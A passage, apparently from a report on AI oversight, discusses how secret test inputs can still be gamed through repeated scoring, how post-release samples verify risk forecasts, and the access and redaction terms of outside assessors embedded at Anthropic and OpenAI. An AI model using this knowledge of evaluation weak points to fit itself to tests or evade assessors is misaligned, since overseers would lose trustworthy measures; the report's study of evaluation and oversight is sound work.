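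Keeping test inputs secret stops a developer from training on them. But Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust defense, because information can leak and outsiders can learn the rule by watching its decisions. Secret test inputs have the same weakness, because a developer who gets a score after every round of training can keep the changes that raise it, and so fit the model to the test without seeing the inputs. An assessor can limit this by allowing few attempts, reporting only rough scores and replacing inputs after use. Recent user conversations are a convenient source of new inputs, because nobody could have trained on them before users wrote them.

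Checks after release are the only defense in the table that measures what users and the model do. They need enough data to tell a good forecast from a bad one. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 20, a sample of 700,000 conversations, the number Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4, should contain about 140 cases instead of the predicted 70. A sample of 20,000 should contain about 4 instead of 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample also has to include inputs that the forecaster did not flag, because successful gaming would appear there.

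### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

All of these defenses depend on the developer applying them honestly, which is the main argument for letting outsiders check. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

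That power has already had a large effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers can't check the reasoning for themselves.

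Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, even though the terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. The company's feedback led only to minor changes, none of which affected the conclusions. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Although the two cases concern different subjects, they suggest that assessors with deeper access may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

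OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, confirms that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

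| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of training and test runs | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports that can explain the limits on the work |

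Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

Money can also compromise an assessor. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

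The Transluce terms have two important gaps for checking forecasts. The listed access covers OpenAI's tests and the records of earlier test runs, so Transluce could examine a grader or look for signs that a model had trained on test inputs. That access does not include users' conversations, which Transluce would need to compare a forecast with what happened after release. Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models, so it could not publicly challenge a forecast before the model's release, when a warning would be most useful. It could still keep a dated copy of the forecast and the grader, and publish its verdict once the model was released.
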